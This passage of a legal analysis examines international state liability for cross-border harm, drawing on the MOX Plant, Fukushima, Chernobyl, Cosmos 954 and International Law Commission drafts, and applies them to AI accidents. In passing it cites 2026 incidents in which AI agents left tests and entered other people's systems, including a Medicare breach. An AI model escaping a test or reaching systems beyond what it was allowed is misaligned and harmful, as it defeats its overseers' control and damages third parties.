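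Little of the Court's reasoning is specific to climate change, however. The Court based its account of the duty on Trail Smelter, Corfu Channel and the river cases, and paragraph 433 covers every kind of wrongful act. A court hearing a dispute about a dangerous reactor or dam would probably follow the same reasoning. A claim about AI would still face the difficulty that the duty protects the environment and may not cover purely digital harm.

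A state that wins without proving harm gets no money, but it may get a court order. According to the Court, a state may have to revoke laws or administrative measures to end a breach, and a competent court could order a state with an inadequate climate plan to adopt a proper one. By the same logic, a court could order a frontier state to start inspecting its laboratories. But a claimant may receive little in practice. In 2015 the judges refused every order Nicaragua requested over the road, even though they agreed unanimously that Costa Rica should have assessed it.

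### Ireland and the MOX Plant

In two disputes over nuclear risks, states tried to stop a harm before it happened. The first was about a plant at Sellafield, on England's Irish Sea coast, that made reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides (MOX). Ireland feared radioactive discharges, accidents and terrorist attacks. It argued that Britain was relying on an inadequate environmental assessment from 1993 and had not cooperated properly.

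Britain approved the plant in October 2001. Ireland began an arbitration under the Law of the Sea Convention and asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to suspend the approval until the arbitrators could meet. The tribunal refused on 3 December 2001 because it did not consider the matter urgent enough. Britain had said that the plant would cause no extra shipments of radioactive material until well into 2002, and the judges put this assurance on record. They also ordered the two governments to exchange information about the risks to the Irish Sea, monitor them, and work out measures to prevent pollution.

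The arbitrators refused to halt the plant in 2003 because Ireland had not shown that the plant would cause serious harm to the sea before they could decide the case. They then suspended the proceedings over a question of European law. In 2006 the European Court of Justice held that Ireland had breached its obligations as a member state by taking the dispute outside the European courts. Ireland withdrew its claim, and no tribunal decided whether Britain had taken enough care. The plant lost its Japanese customers after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and closed for commercial reasons.

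### Japan's treated water

The Fukushima accident led to the second dispute. Water that had cooled the damaged reactors filled more than a thousand tanks. Treatment removes most of the radioactive substances from the water but not tritium, a form of hydrogen. In April 2021 Japan decided to dilute the treated water and release it into the Pacific over about thirty years. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, told officials to look into asking the law of the sea tribunal to stop the release, but South Korea never brought a case.

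In July 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Japan's plan to release treated water from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant met international safety standards and would have a negligible radiological effect on people and the environment. A state bringing a claim against Japan would have had to contradict that finding. Japan began the release that August, and China banned Japanese seafood the same day. In September 2024 the two governments announced that China would take part in extra monitoring under the agency and take its own samples. China partly lifted its ban in 2025, then stopped imports again that November during a dispute over Taiwan.

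Neither Ireland nor Japan's neighbours stopped the activity they objected to, but Ireland got an order for information and monitoring, and China got access to samples. Recipient states could reasonably hope for similar concessions on AI. They would have more trouble providing evidence of the risk, because AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency that both sides might accept as a judge. A frontier state would also lack such a body to vouch for its precautions.

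### A likely loss and a disastrous one

Suppose a recipient state faces two risks from AI systems in a frontier state. Each year there is a 50 per cent chance that agents will jam the controls of its main port and cause $100 million of damage. There is also a 0.1 per cent annual chance that an accident will wreck much of its power grid and cost $1 trillion, more than half of Australia's annual economic output.

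| | Port | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in any year | 50% | 0.1% |
| Damage if it happens | $100 million | $1 trillion |
| Expected loss per year | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Chance of at least one accident in ten years | 99.9% | 1% |

The expected loss (probability times damage) is twenty times higher for the grid. But the state would have to wait about 693 years for an even chance of seeing the grid fail.

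Both risks fall within the International Law Commission's definition, the port's as a high probability of significant harm and the grid's as a low probability of disastrous harm. If the port accident had only a 0.1 per cent chance of happening, it would probably fall outside, because the Commission wanted to avoid imposing duties on "virtually any activity". The Commission describes a spectrum of risks and leaves the threshold to be decided case by case. It gives no rule for deciding whether a 0.1 per cent chance of $50 billion of damage counts, even though the expected loss is the same as for the original risk to the port.

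Trail Smelter requires "clear and convincing evidence" of an injury, which lawyers usually take to mean that the injury is highly probable. If a claimant had to prove in January that the accident would happen by December, it would lose in both cases. Even odds fall short of that standard, and odds of one in a thousand fall far short.

A fairer test would require clear and convincing evidence that the risk exists. The port's owner could then rely on its records. If the yearly risk were 50 per cent, ten years without an accident would be about a one-in-a-thousand coincidence, so a decade of data would settle most disputes about the risk. For the grid, a decade without an accident is almost certain whether the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent or zero. Ruling out a risk of 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence from the record alone would take about 3,000 years without an accident. The claimant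 would have to rely on engineering studies, near misses and expert opinion, which are much easier to dispute.

The larger risk is therefore harder to prove. A claim made after the damage would also be worth less, since few companies or governments could pay $1 trillion, whereas the port's owner can wait for the damage and then claim compensation.

The Trail Smelter standard need not apply at the earliest stage. In the 2015 case, the Court held that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental impact of its road, and nobody had to quantify the probability of harm for it to reach that conclusion. A state worried about its grid would similarly have a better chance arguing that the frontier state had never assessed the danger than demanding that it shut anything down.

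### When the experts disagree

Catastrophic AI risk resembles the grid more than the port, and experts disagree about it much more than they do about emissions. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the article by the three Hong Kong law professors, cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This finding gives little indication of how likely such a catastrophe is. The article acknowledges that scientists have not agreed on a probability, but describes general agreement that the risk is above zero.

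A state can still have a claim when experts disagree about the size of a risk. Suppose half the experts put the yearly chance of the grid accident at one in a thousand and the other half at one in ten thousand. Even on the lower estimate, the expected loss is $100 million a year, twice that of the port. A court could find that the frontier state owed some care without choosing between the experts, though the choice would affect how much care it owed.

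The judges took a similar shortcut in the 2015 judgment. Costa Rica's expert estimated that the road sent about 75,000 tonnes of sediment into the river each year, while Nicaragua's estimated 190,000 to 250,000. The judges did not decide between the estimates, because even Nicaragua's figures came to no more than 2 per cent of the river's load. A claimant could use the same reasoning in reverse if a frontier state's own experts or developers accepted that there was a small chance of disaster, and build its case on their estimate.

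The claim is much harder to establish if half the experts believe that the accident cannot happen. The claimant then needs to show "plausible indications" of risk, which a state may not disregard under the climate opinion. A credible account of how the accident could happen would help, especially if test results or near misses support it. The 2026 incidents are good evidence that agents can leave a test and enter other people's systems. They are weaker evidence that an agent could wreck a national grid, and weaker still that AI could end humanity. A court might find the claim about the end of humanity no better founded than Nicaragua's argument about toxic lorries.

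Precaution partly answers this problem. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The International Law Commission also accepts that prevention can involve acting "by way of abundant caution". A frontier state therefore could not justify inaction merely because its scientists disagreed. But precaution does not supply missing evidence, and the limit to "cost-effective" measures favours cheap ones, such as isolating tests from the internet and requiring developers to report escapes. It would rarely justify closing an industry because of a risk that half the experts deny.

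Under current law, a claim that a frontier state must stop developing advanced AI would almost certainly fail, but other states could reasonably argue, at least for physical harm, that the frontier state must investigate the risk and take inexpensive precautions.

### The right to life

The right to life, on which Druzin, Boute and Ramsden base their argument, offers a way around some of these difficulties. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, wrote in its 2018 comment on the right that a state may violate it by failing to address a foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies.

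A state owes this duty mainly to people in its own territory or under its jurisdiction. The committee would extend it to people abroad whose lives the state's activities directly and foreseeably affect, but the United States has long rejected such extensions. The European Court of Human Rights has also been cautious, and in 2024 it refused to hear a complaint by six young people in Portugal about the emissions of 32 other countries. This limit matters less for the worst accidents, because an AI system that threatened all of humanity would also threaten the frontier state's own citizens, and a government that protected them would protect everyone else. The limit still matters for an accident that harmed only the recipient state.

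One objection is that this argument would make every risky industry unlawful. If a government violated the right to life whenever it tolerated a danger, it could not lawfully permit chemical works, airports or virus laboratories, which all put lives at risk. The same objection applies to Brunnée's view that a state can breach the duty of prevention without causing harm.

Distinguishing an activity from the precautions taken against its risks answers much of the objection. According to the International Law Commission, a state's failure to take precautions does not make the activity unlawful. For example, international law does not prohibit a virus laboratory, but a government breaches its obligations if it never inspects the laboratory. It can remedy that breach without closing the laboratory.

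The objection is stronger against the idea that any risk above zero is enough. If somebody values the survival of humanity at a million times the $1 trillion grid accident, even a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of extinction has an expected cost of $1 billion, the same as the grid accident. Almost any powerful technology could meet that test, including ones that might save lives. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden rely on more than a risk above zero, since they also cite experts who consider the chance "non-trivial". A court would still need a threshold of evidence before ordering a government to act, and the test of plausible indications is the best available.

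## Why did no state claim compensation for Chernobyl?

Early on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. Other countries could soon point to actual damage, not just a risk of it. Their case also seemed strong because the Soviet state ran the plant and could not blame a private company. The operators had been testing how long the reactor would keep producing electricity after a power cut. Malone writes that they switched off the emergency cooling, against Soviet safety rules, and blocked signals that might have shut the reactor down, and that the Soviet Union acknowledged negligence. But no foreign government ever presented the Soviet Union with a formal claim.

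### Two days without a warning

On Monday 28 April, a worker at a Swedish nuclear plant walked past a radiation detector and set off its alarm. The Swedes checked their own plant, then found unusually high readings at monitoring stations throughout the country. The contamination in Sweden was the first sign of the accident outside the Soviet Union, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl*.

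On 29 April the British government told its embassy in Moscow to demand information, and the embassy got a briefing the next day. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's list of declassified files (2017) calls the briefing "belated". On 6 May Charles Powell, the prime minister's private secretary, noted "poor Soviet performance on their obligations". The Soviet ambassador rejected similar criticism from the G7.

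Those obligations were unclear. In 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had issued guidelines on reporting accidents, but they were only recommendations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). Governments adopted a binding convention on notification in September 1986, after the accident.

Sweden found out about the Chernobyl accident by itself within two days because it had radiation detectors. Australia had nothing comparable to alert it to the Medicare breach, and learned of it 84 days later from OpenAI's email.

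### Losses from milk to lamb

Shifting winds brought the radiation into central Europe by 5 May. The European Community banned fresh food from Eastern Europe, and Polish mothers fought over doses of iodine for their children. Farmers across the continent could not sell milk, eggs, vegetables or livestock, either because the food was contaminated or because buyers feared it might be.

Malone collected estimates from press reports of the time, and they measure very different things. In May, Italian farmers said they were losing $3.3 million a day, and the West German government thought its damages might run into billions. The import ban cost Poland $1 million that month. In June, Austrian farmers asked their own government for nearly $5.5 million because it had failed to enforce its controls on vegetable sales.

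In Britain the worst losses came later, after sheep had grazed on grass soaked by contaminated rain. On 20 June the government banned sheep movements in most of Cumbria and north Wales, and it soon added parts of Scotland. About 10,000 British farms were under restrictions in 1986 and 1987, according to the Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2003). The limit was 1,000 becquerels per kilo of meat. The Economist's *U.K. lamb sales victim of Chernobyl fall-out* reported that a person would have had to eat 350 grams of lamb at that limit every day for a year to reach the internationally accepted exposure. Supermarkets stopped buying lamb anyway, and prices fell by a quarter to a third.

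### Threats and reserved rights

Several governments and many farmers talked about making the Soviet Union pay. The table draws mainly on Malone's list and on Hansard (1986), the official record of the British Parliament.

| Who | What they did in 1986 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | Called on the Soviet Union on 15 May to compensate Western European farmers | No joint claim. The British minister chairing the Community's Council of Ministers had no plans to coordinate one |
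| West Germany | Demanded that Moscow pay for farm losses that German law obliged Bonn to compensate | No formal claim. It compensated its own citizens |
| Sweden | Studied a lawsuit but thought it unlikely | Decided by late 1987 to give other efforts priority |
| Britain | Reserved its right to claim on 10 July | Never claimed |
| Individual farmers | An Italian sued in Italy for $730, and a Belgian said he would sue for $1,500 | Poor prospects. Malone calls recovery uncertain and enforcement "virtually impossible" |

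The American state of Oregon also said it would bill Moscow $73,000 for testing its air, water and vegetables.

Britain postponed a claim and never made one. In July 1986 a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that the government would not present a claim until it had assessed the full damage (Hansard). Asked in December 1988 to press Mikhail Gorbachev for compensation, Margaret Thatcher referred her questioner to that answer (Hansard 1988). In January 1996, in reply to Michael Jopling, who had been agriculture minister at the time of the accident, the government explained that it had been "unrealistic to expect the Soviet Union to honour such claims" (Hansard 1996).

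### Why the claims went no further

British ministers repeatedly cited the lack of a treaty. The Paris and Vienna conventions of the early 1960s made nuclear operators liable for damage across borders without proof of fault, but the Soviet Union had joined neither. Prime Minister John Major pointed this out in Hansard (1991) when an MP asked what compensation Britain had received. The Soviet Union also had no special law on compensating nuclear victims, so foreign farmers could not rely on one in its courts. The United States and Japan had not joined the conventions either when they had their own worst reactor accidents (chapter in *Nuclear Compensation*, ed. Miyazaki, 2021).

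An earlier accident suggests that a treaty would have helped states claim compensation. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, crashed in northern Canada. Both countries had joined a 1972 treaty on damage by space objects. Canada spent C$14 million on the clean-up and claimed about C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

Soviet membership of a nuclear liability convention might not have helped the sheep farmers much. Neither the Paris Convention nor the Vienna Convention covered damage in countries outside it, and the Western European states had built their regime around the Paris Convention. If the Soviet Union had joined only the Vienna Convention, farmers in those states would still have had no claim under it, because governments did not agree to link the two regimes until 1988. The conventions also dealt mainly with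 injury and property damage, so it would have been debatable whether they covered healthy lambs that nobody wanted to buy.

A court case was never likely, because the Soviet Union had not accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, as the Los Angeles Times reported that May. The United States had withdrawn its own acceptance the previous October. An opposition MP told the House of Commons that farmers whose lambs had missed the market could not wait for the Court in any case, according to Hansard. But a government can bill another without going to court, as Canada did over the satellite. The jurisdiction problem therefore explains why no state sued much better than it explains why none made a formal diplomatic claim.

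Customary law was uncertain too. Swedish officials wrote in December 1987 that customary principles might support a claim, but called the issues legally and technically complex. Malone set out three possible grounds: strict liability for ultrahazardous activities, failure to take reasonable care, and pollution beyond what neighbours can reasonably be expected to endure. She thought strict liability was the weakest, but claimants would hardly have needed it, because they could have cited the operators' switching off of the emergency cooling as a failure to take reasonable care. It was more doubtful whether they could recover the cost of precautions or of harm to the environment. A separate claim over the late warning would probably have been modest, because two more days would have let farmers bring some animals indoors but not prevent rain from contaminating the hills.

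Damage would have been hard to prove. Cancers from low doses may take years to appear, and a claimant would struggle to show that radiation from Chernobyl had caused a particular one. The immediate cause of losses from food bans was often a decision by the victim's own government. The Soviet Union questioned whether such precautions were necessary and maintained that its neighbours had suffered little or no damage. Market losses were also hard to attribute to the accident. British lamb was already selling for 18 per cent less before the scare, in a market full of British and New Zealand meat.

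Still, governments measured the losses well enough to compensate their own farmers. Britain had said it would assess the damage before deciding whether to make a claim, but it then paid its farmers and claimed nothing. Difficulty in proving losses would normally reduce a claim, but it is not a good reason to make none, particularly for animals that farmers could not legally sell.

Britain's fear of setting a precedent is well documented. In June 1986 the agriculture minister said that the government was considering compensation but hesitated because a claim might encourage Scandinavian countries to claim for damage from British acid rain. The international lawyer Philippe Sands writes that Britain's position was also complicated by disputes over radioactive pollution of the Irish Sea from Sellafield and alleged damage in Australia from British nuclear tests in the 1950s. The minister's remark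 is good evidence because the concern was awkward to admit. But fear of a precedent cannot explain why Sweden made no claim, since a precedent on pollution from abroad would have strengthened Sweden's position on acid rain.

Sweden, Britain and West Germany had nuclear plants of their own, which Patricia Birnie and Alan Boyle's textbook lists among the main reasons no state claimed compensation. There was nervousness in Britain about reactors at home. On 3 May the government's chief scientific adviser suggested that Thatcher avoid saying a similar accident could not happen there. The same day Walter Marshall, who ran the electricity generating board, told her party that refuelling some British reactors was "comparable in concept". Neither man was discussing compensation, however. Austria is a useful test of the textbook's explanation because its voters had decided in 1978 not to start up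 the country's only nuclear power plant. Its government brought no claim either, although Austrian farmers urged it to sue.

**East-West relations** are harder to weigh. Sweden said it preferred to prioritise "endeavours of another nature", which could mean cooperation on safety. By September, Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev were both calling for international action on nuclear safety, and judging only from the timing, a dispute over money might have got in the way. Hostility alone did not prevent claims, because Canada had pursued one over the satellite during the Cold War and recovered half of what it asked. By 1996, at least in the British account, the government no longer thought Moscow would have paid.

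Probably no single explanation covers every country. Fear of setting a precedent and worry about domestic reactors help explain why Britain made no claim, but for Austria the main remaining explanations are the lack of a treaty, the lack of a court and the expectation of a refusal. These obstacles would have deterred a government even if it thought the law was on its side.

### Who paid

Victims outside the Soviet Union had to rely on ordinary domestic law or on "the political will of their own governments", according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume. Britain set up three compensation schemes for sheep producers (Hansard). Bellona estimates that payments to sheep farms cost British taxpayers £13 million. Welsh farmers alone had received more than £8.9 million by 1998 (Brady 1998, *Chernobyl compensation for Welsh farmers nears £9m*).

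West Germany defined its losses more broadly. Under its Atomic Energy Act, it paid people who had kept cattle indoors, destroyed spring vegetables or turned milk into cheese. It also paid for replacing the sand in playgrounds, for cancelled open-air meetings and for business that travel firms lost in Eastern Europe. A tribunal that followed Trail Smelter on indirect losses would probably have rejected several of these claims.

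The Soviet Union offered foreigners no compensation, but between 1986 and 1991 it spent about $18 billion at home on the consequences of the accident. After it broke up, Belarus and Ukraine demanded compensation from Russia, according to a 2002 report by the United Nations Development Programme and UNICEF. These were demands between states, but they arose partly from the division of Soviet debts and duties. Western governments, which had claimed no compensation, sent aid. In 1999 the lawyer Justin Mellor put the aid that Ukraine had secured for closing the plant and cleaning up at $2.3 billion, and called this the "polluter gets paid principle".

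### What the silence means

Birnie and Boyle treat the absence of claims as the most telling evidence of how states behave after such an accident. They conclude that this absence is hard to reconcile with strict liability, no matter how many scholars support that standard. In their view, current customary law makes a state responsible only for loss that due diligence would have prevented.

Chernobyl was avoidable, so the Soviet Union would have owed its neighbours compensation even if customary international law required only careless states to pay. None of them claimed it. The absence of claims is therefore evidence against both a duty to pay regardless of fault and a duty to pay only when careless. If governments had other reasons not to claim, it is evidence against neither.

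Ved Nanda and George Pring, two American professors of environmental law, prefer the second reading. They call the missing claims a notable exception to state practice and suggest that other nuclear states did not want to set a precedent that could later be used against them. On this view, the rule still stands because states did not stay silent out of a belief that it didn't exist.

The British and Swedish records support Nanda and Pring. Custom depends on what states accept as law, and a government that formally reserves its right to compensation evidently thinks it may have one. According to Hansard, Britain did so within three months of the accident and raised the matter with a visiting Soviet official, Vsevolod Murakhovsky. Sweden also said there were principles it could have relied on. However, reserving a right commits a government to nothing, and a right that no state exercised after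 the worst accident in the nuclear industry's history is of little use to the next victim.

The Soviet Union's spending on its own people is weak evidence for either side, because a government may look after its citizens for reasons of domestic law or politics without accepting any duty to foreigners. The most defensible conclusion is that Chernobyl did not weaken the duty of care but gave no support to a customary duty to pay compensation, and certainly none to a duty to pay without fault.

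### Would an ally claim?

If an AI accident in a frontier state harmed one of its allies, the ally would face several of the same obstacles. There is no liability treaty for AI, and the United States still does not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The customary duty to prevent harm is better established now than in 1986, at least for the environment, but whether it applies to software is disputed.

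Even a treaty would not remove every doubt. Suttenberg (2016) finds that the nuclear conventions are workable when damage across borders stays under $1 billion, but increasingly untenable after larger accidents. Suttenberg thinks general international law could probably fill the gap, but with many uncertainties.

Some harm from an AI accident would be easier to prove, because a hospital can count cancelled operations more easily than a doctor can trace a cancer to caesium from Chernobyl. The need for precautions would be harder to prove. If a health ministry disconnected all its hospitals after hearing that an agent had entered one of them, the frontier state could reply, as Moscow did, that the precaution was unnecessary.

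Some allies would fear setting a precedent more than others. Britain hosts Google DeepMind's headquarters and might hesitate to establish a rule that others could use against it. A typical recipient state has much less to fear from a rule on AI accidents, just as Austria had less to fear from one on reactors. Such a state might still worry about its own cyber operations, or about data centres on its territory that run other countries' models.

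Neither the Cold War explanation nor Britain's belief that a claim was unrealistic would apply to an American ally harmed by an AI accident. An American government would have more reason to satisfy an ally than Moscow had to satisfy Welsh farmers. But allies may avoid a public claim because they depend on the frontier state for defence and want its companies' technology. After the Medicare breach, Australia complained publicly about OpenAI, not the American government.

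Allies have sometimes settled such matters by paying compensation without a legal ruling. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died. The United States paid Japan $2 million the following year, without reference to legal liability. After an American bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966, the United States took responsibility for removing the radioactive material and paid compensation. The US government's own forces caused the harm in both cases, so the payments are weak evidence of what it would do for the victims of a private laboratory.

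## Why have states resisted liability for private activities?

After the *Lucky Dragon* and Palomares, the United States paid for harm done by its own armed forces. Governments have been much less willing to promise payment for harm done by private companies, particularly when nobody has broken a rule. The International Law Commission worked on the problem from 1978 to 2006. A rapporteur initially proposed that states should pay, but the Commission eventually recommended that companies pay instead.

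### Twenty-eight years of drafts

Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who drafted much of the early work on state responsibility, wanted a separate topic for lawful but risky activities such as nuclear power and space flight. He thought a duty to pay for taking a risk has an entirely different basis from a duty to pay for doing wrong. The separation was also diplomatically attractive because it let a government pay without admitting wrongdoing.

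Some lawyers thought the separation was a mistake. Van Dyke quotes M. B. Akehurst, who wrote in 1985 that running a smelter is lawful but discharging its fumes across a border is not, so the ordinary law on wrongful acts can deal with the fumes. This argument covers discharges that break a rule, but not accidents that happen despite due care.

The first rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, mainly wanted to help states agree on how to run dangerous activities without banning them. He called the question of who would pay "a secondary consideration". Under his outline of the early 1980s, a state that failed to inform or consult its neighbours would not face a claim for that failure alone.

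Julio Barboza of Argentina took over in 1985 and went further. According to Pemmaraju, who later succeeded him, Barboza at first relied on strict liability for the state itself, which would pay whether or not it had been careless. Critics objected that the activities were lawful. By the mid-1990s he had retreated to holding the state liable only if it had failed to take due care, and the operator liable regardless of fault.

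Developing countries had a different worry, that they would have to answer for processes that foreign companies understood far better than their own officials did. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The gas stayed inside India, but if it had crossed a border, India would have been answerable as the state of origin. In 1989 Barboza proposed that a state should answer only if it knew of the risk or had the means of knowing. He then revised the proposal to presume that the state knew unless the evidence showed otherwise, which did not satisfy the developing countries. A country that hosts a data centre for a foreign AI company could make the same complaint today.

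The International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996) contains the most ambitious complete draft of liability rules. The draft would require "compensation or other relief" for significant harm from a risky activity, even if the activity remained lawful. But the two states would have to negotiate the amount, considering how careful the state of origin had been, how much each state benefited from the activity, and what compensation the victims could already get. The guiding principle was that the victim should not bear "the entire loss", so the victim could still bear most of it. Applied to AI, the draft would let a frontier state argue that it should pay less because the recipient state's hospitals and banks use the frontier state's models.

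In 1997 another working group recommended finishing the rules on prevention first and leaving liability for later, because prevention was nearly ready and governments still disagreed about liability. Most of those that commented, including China, Brazil and Italy, wanted the liability work completed, while Britain, Japan and the Czech Republic preferred to abandon it. The Commission finished its prevention articles in 2001. Splitting the topic also let governments endorse a duty of care without committing to pay compensation.

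### What the 2006 principles ask for

Under the 2006 principles, each state should make the operator liable without proof of fault and ensure that money is available for prompt and adequate compensation. The state should require the operator to carry insurance or another financial guarantee and, in appropriate cases, require an industry fund. If these sources are insufficient, the state should ensure that more money is available.

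Suppose an AI accident does $5 billion of damage abroad. The law caps the developer's liability at $1 billion, which the principles permit if victims can still get adequate compensation, and an industry fund adds another $1 billion. The frontier state should then ensure that more money is available, but the principles do not oblige it to pay the remaining $3 billion itself. The International Law Commission considered it unnecessary to fix each party's share or "precisely identify the role" of the state. It also accepted that a law or treaty might make someone other than the operator liable, provided that person or company controls the activity. For AI, the liable party could be the developer, the customer who gave the agent its task, or both.

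When governments debated a draft in 2004, some objected to a "hint of residual State liability", according to the United Nations summary of the debate, which does not name them. They argued that private operators conduct most of the activities concerned, and that state funding was exceptional and mainly for nuclear accidents. One suggestion was to confine residual liability to ultrahazardous activities, since a state that authorises those should also assume the risk. A few delegations took the opposite view, arguing that the state already had a prima facie duty to compensate under the Corfu Channel principle.

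The principles have not changed. The UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022) contains a resolution that commends them to governments "once again" and puts them back on the agenda for the session beginning in 2027.

### A satellite in the Northwest Territories

Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, by contrast, a state must pay for any damage its space objects, including privately launched ones, cause on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless, and compensation has no upper limit. For collisions in space, the victim must prove fault. According to *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already made a state liable if it launched an object, procured the launch, or supplied the territory or facility.

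The main test of these rules is Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite that re-entered the atmosphere on 24 January 1978 and scattered debris over Canada's Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet Union had given Canada no warning. The Soviet ambassador said that any pollution would be insignificant, but searchers found some fragments radioactive enough to kill. The search operation lasted until October.

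Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979, one day before the convention's deadline of one year after the crash. The documents are in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), published by Japan's space agency, JAXA.

| | Canadian dollars |
|---|---|
| Cost of search and clean-up | 13,970,143.66 |
| Amount claimed | 6,041,174.70 |
| Amount paid | 3,000,000.00 |

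Canada left out of its claim the cost of American help and anything it would have spent anyway, such as the wages of government staff. It relied mainly on the convention, but also argued that the satellite had violated Canadian sovereignty and that absolute liability for such dangerous activities had become a general principle of law.

The two governments held three rounds of talks in 1980 and signed a settlement on 2 April 1981. The payment, about 21 per cent of what Canada had spent, was in "full and final settlement of all matters". Schwartz and Berlin (1982) point out in *After the Fall* that the agreement supports none of Canada's legal arguments in particular, because it did not expressly acknowledge liability. A Canadian commentary, *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989), attributes the figure to earlier lump-sum settlements, politics, and the question of whether the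 talks were worth prolonging.

Canada's method would exclude most of Australia's known costs from the Medicare breach, because they were for government staff time and Canada left ordinary wages out of its claim. Schwartz and Berlin offer more support for recovering the cost of searching. They imagine an army that strays across a border while laying mines and cannot remember where it put them. The neighbour has to sweep the whole area before anyone can safely use the land, even if it finds only a few mines. Schwartz and Berlin would make the army's government pay for the entire sweep. By the same reasoning, a health service that had to check a thousand servers after an agent got into one of them could recover the full cost. But the Trail Smelter tribunal had refused investigation costs, and another commentator on Cosmos 954, P. P. C. Haanappel, denied that the space convention covers the cost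 of preventing damage.

### Why governments accepted it for space

When diplomats negotiated the space treaties, the US and Soviet governments carried out nearly all launches. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that only states should be allowed to operate in space. The United States wanted to allow companies too, and that July it launched Telstar, a communications satellite owned by AT&T. The 1967 treaty compromised by letting companies take part but requiring states to authorise them, supervise them and be responsible for their activities. Governments thus accepted this responsibility when the private space industry barely existed and could not lobby much against it.

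The promise also seemed unlikely to cost much. Schwartz and Berlin cite a 1979 newspaper count of at least 45 cases in which rocket or satellite debris from one country had been found in another. The only known casualty was a Cuban cow. People on the ground could do nothing to protect themselves, so it was hard to argue that they should share the loss. The superpowers probably also wanted other countries to tolerate satellites passing overhead without permission.

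The Space Liability Convention was easier for states to accept because its procedure for settling claims is weak. If negotiations fail, either side can demand a claims commission, but the commission's award is binding only if both have agreed to that. Canada abstained when the General Assembly approved the text in 1971. It wanted the law of the victim's country to determine the compensation, so that a person hit by a foreign satellite would not receive less than someone injured in a more ordinary way.

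By 2005, states had applied the liability rules only once, over Cosmos 954, according to LegaCarta's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*. But the rules may have influenced behaviour in other cases. In July 1979, days before the American space station Skylab fell to earth, NASA's general counsel announced that there was "no question" that the United States would pay for damage. A claimant would only have to show that Skylab had caused it. The debris landed in Australia, hurt nobody and led to no claim. The announcement was very close to an assurance against accidents, made by a state already bound by treaty to pay.

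### Treaties that governments left on the shelf

Elsewhere, governments have usually tried to make operators pay. They have negotiated several treaties to do this, but have often not ratified the ones they signed.

| Treaty | Subject | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Liability Convention, 1969 | Oil spills from tankers | In force in 1975, and widely ratified |
| Lugano Convention, 1993 | Activities dangerous to the environment | No ratifications in its first 30 years |
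| Hazardous and Noxious Substances Convention, 1996 | Chemicals and other dangerous cargo at sea | Not in force 25 years later |
| Basel Protocol, 1999 | Shipments of hazardous waste | Still short of the 20 ratifications it needed after 20 years |
| Kiev Protocol, 2003 | Industrial accidents on shared rivers and lakes | One ratification, by Hungary, in 20 years |
| Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Protocol, 2010 | Genetically modified organisms | In force in 2018, but leaves most rules on payment to national law |

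Nuclear treaties can be slow too. A 2004 revision of the Paris Convention took effect only in 2022.

One delegation in the 2004 debate blamed the failure of the Lugano Convention on its provisions for harm to the environment itself, which is hard to price. It recommended the Kiev Protocol's narrower approach, which limits part of that liability to lost income from the use of the water. But the Kiev Protocol has fared almost as badly, so the definition of damage cannot be the whole explanation.

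The oil treaty had the advantage of following a recent disaster, the 1967 wreck of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* off Cornwall, which fouled British and French beaches. Shipowners could also insure against their capped liability, and a second treaty made companies that receive oil contribute to a fund for larger spills. In 2004 another delegation doubted that states would have enough incentive to ratify a general convention on liability. When there has been no recent accident, finance ministries see the new obligations such a convention would create but no victims who would welcome it.

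### How good are the reasons?

**Open-ended cost** explains much of the resistance, including the complaints about residual state liability in 2004. It also explains why the oil treaty, which caps liability, succeeded. The space convention has no cap, but governments expected to pay very little under it. But a cap is not enough by itself, since the treaties on hazardous cargo and waste also limit liability and still gained little support.

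The argument from sovereignty is weaker. A state exercises its sovereignty when it joins a liability treaty, and the 1996 draft would have left it free to continue the activity. According to Pemmaraju, many members of the Commission opposed compulsory settlement of disputes. Sovereignty therefore explains states' resistance to compulsory settlement better than their resistance to liability.

Governments wanted to protect industry, and one aim of the 1996 draft was to facilitate activities that mostly benefit society. This motive explains why states neglected the treaties on operator liability, but not why they resisted state liability, since a chemical company would be better off if its government paid for accidents.

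A state can also fear being both source and victim, as Britain did after Chernobyl, when it worried about liability for its own acid rain. A country that sends out about as much harm as it receives should in theory break even, but its treasury would pay for the harm it caused, while much of the compensation for the harm it suffered would go to farmers and fishermen. A finance minister could reasonably dislike that arrangement.

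The most principled reason is that **the polluter should pay**. If taxpayers cover the damage, the company has less reason to be careful. This justifies making the company pay first, but not leaving victims unpaid when it is bankrupt or has reached its liability cap. A state can also compensate foreign victims and pass the cost on to the company. American law, for example, makes launch companies insure against third-party claims, up to $500 million, although the United States remains liable to other countries under the space convention.

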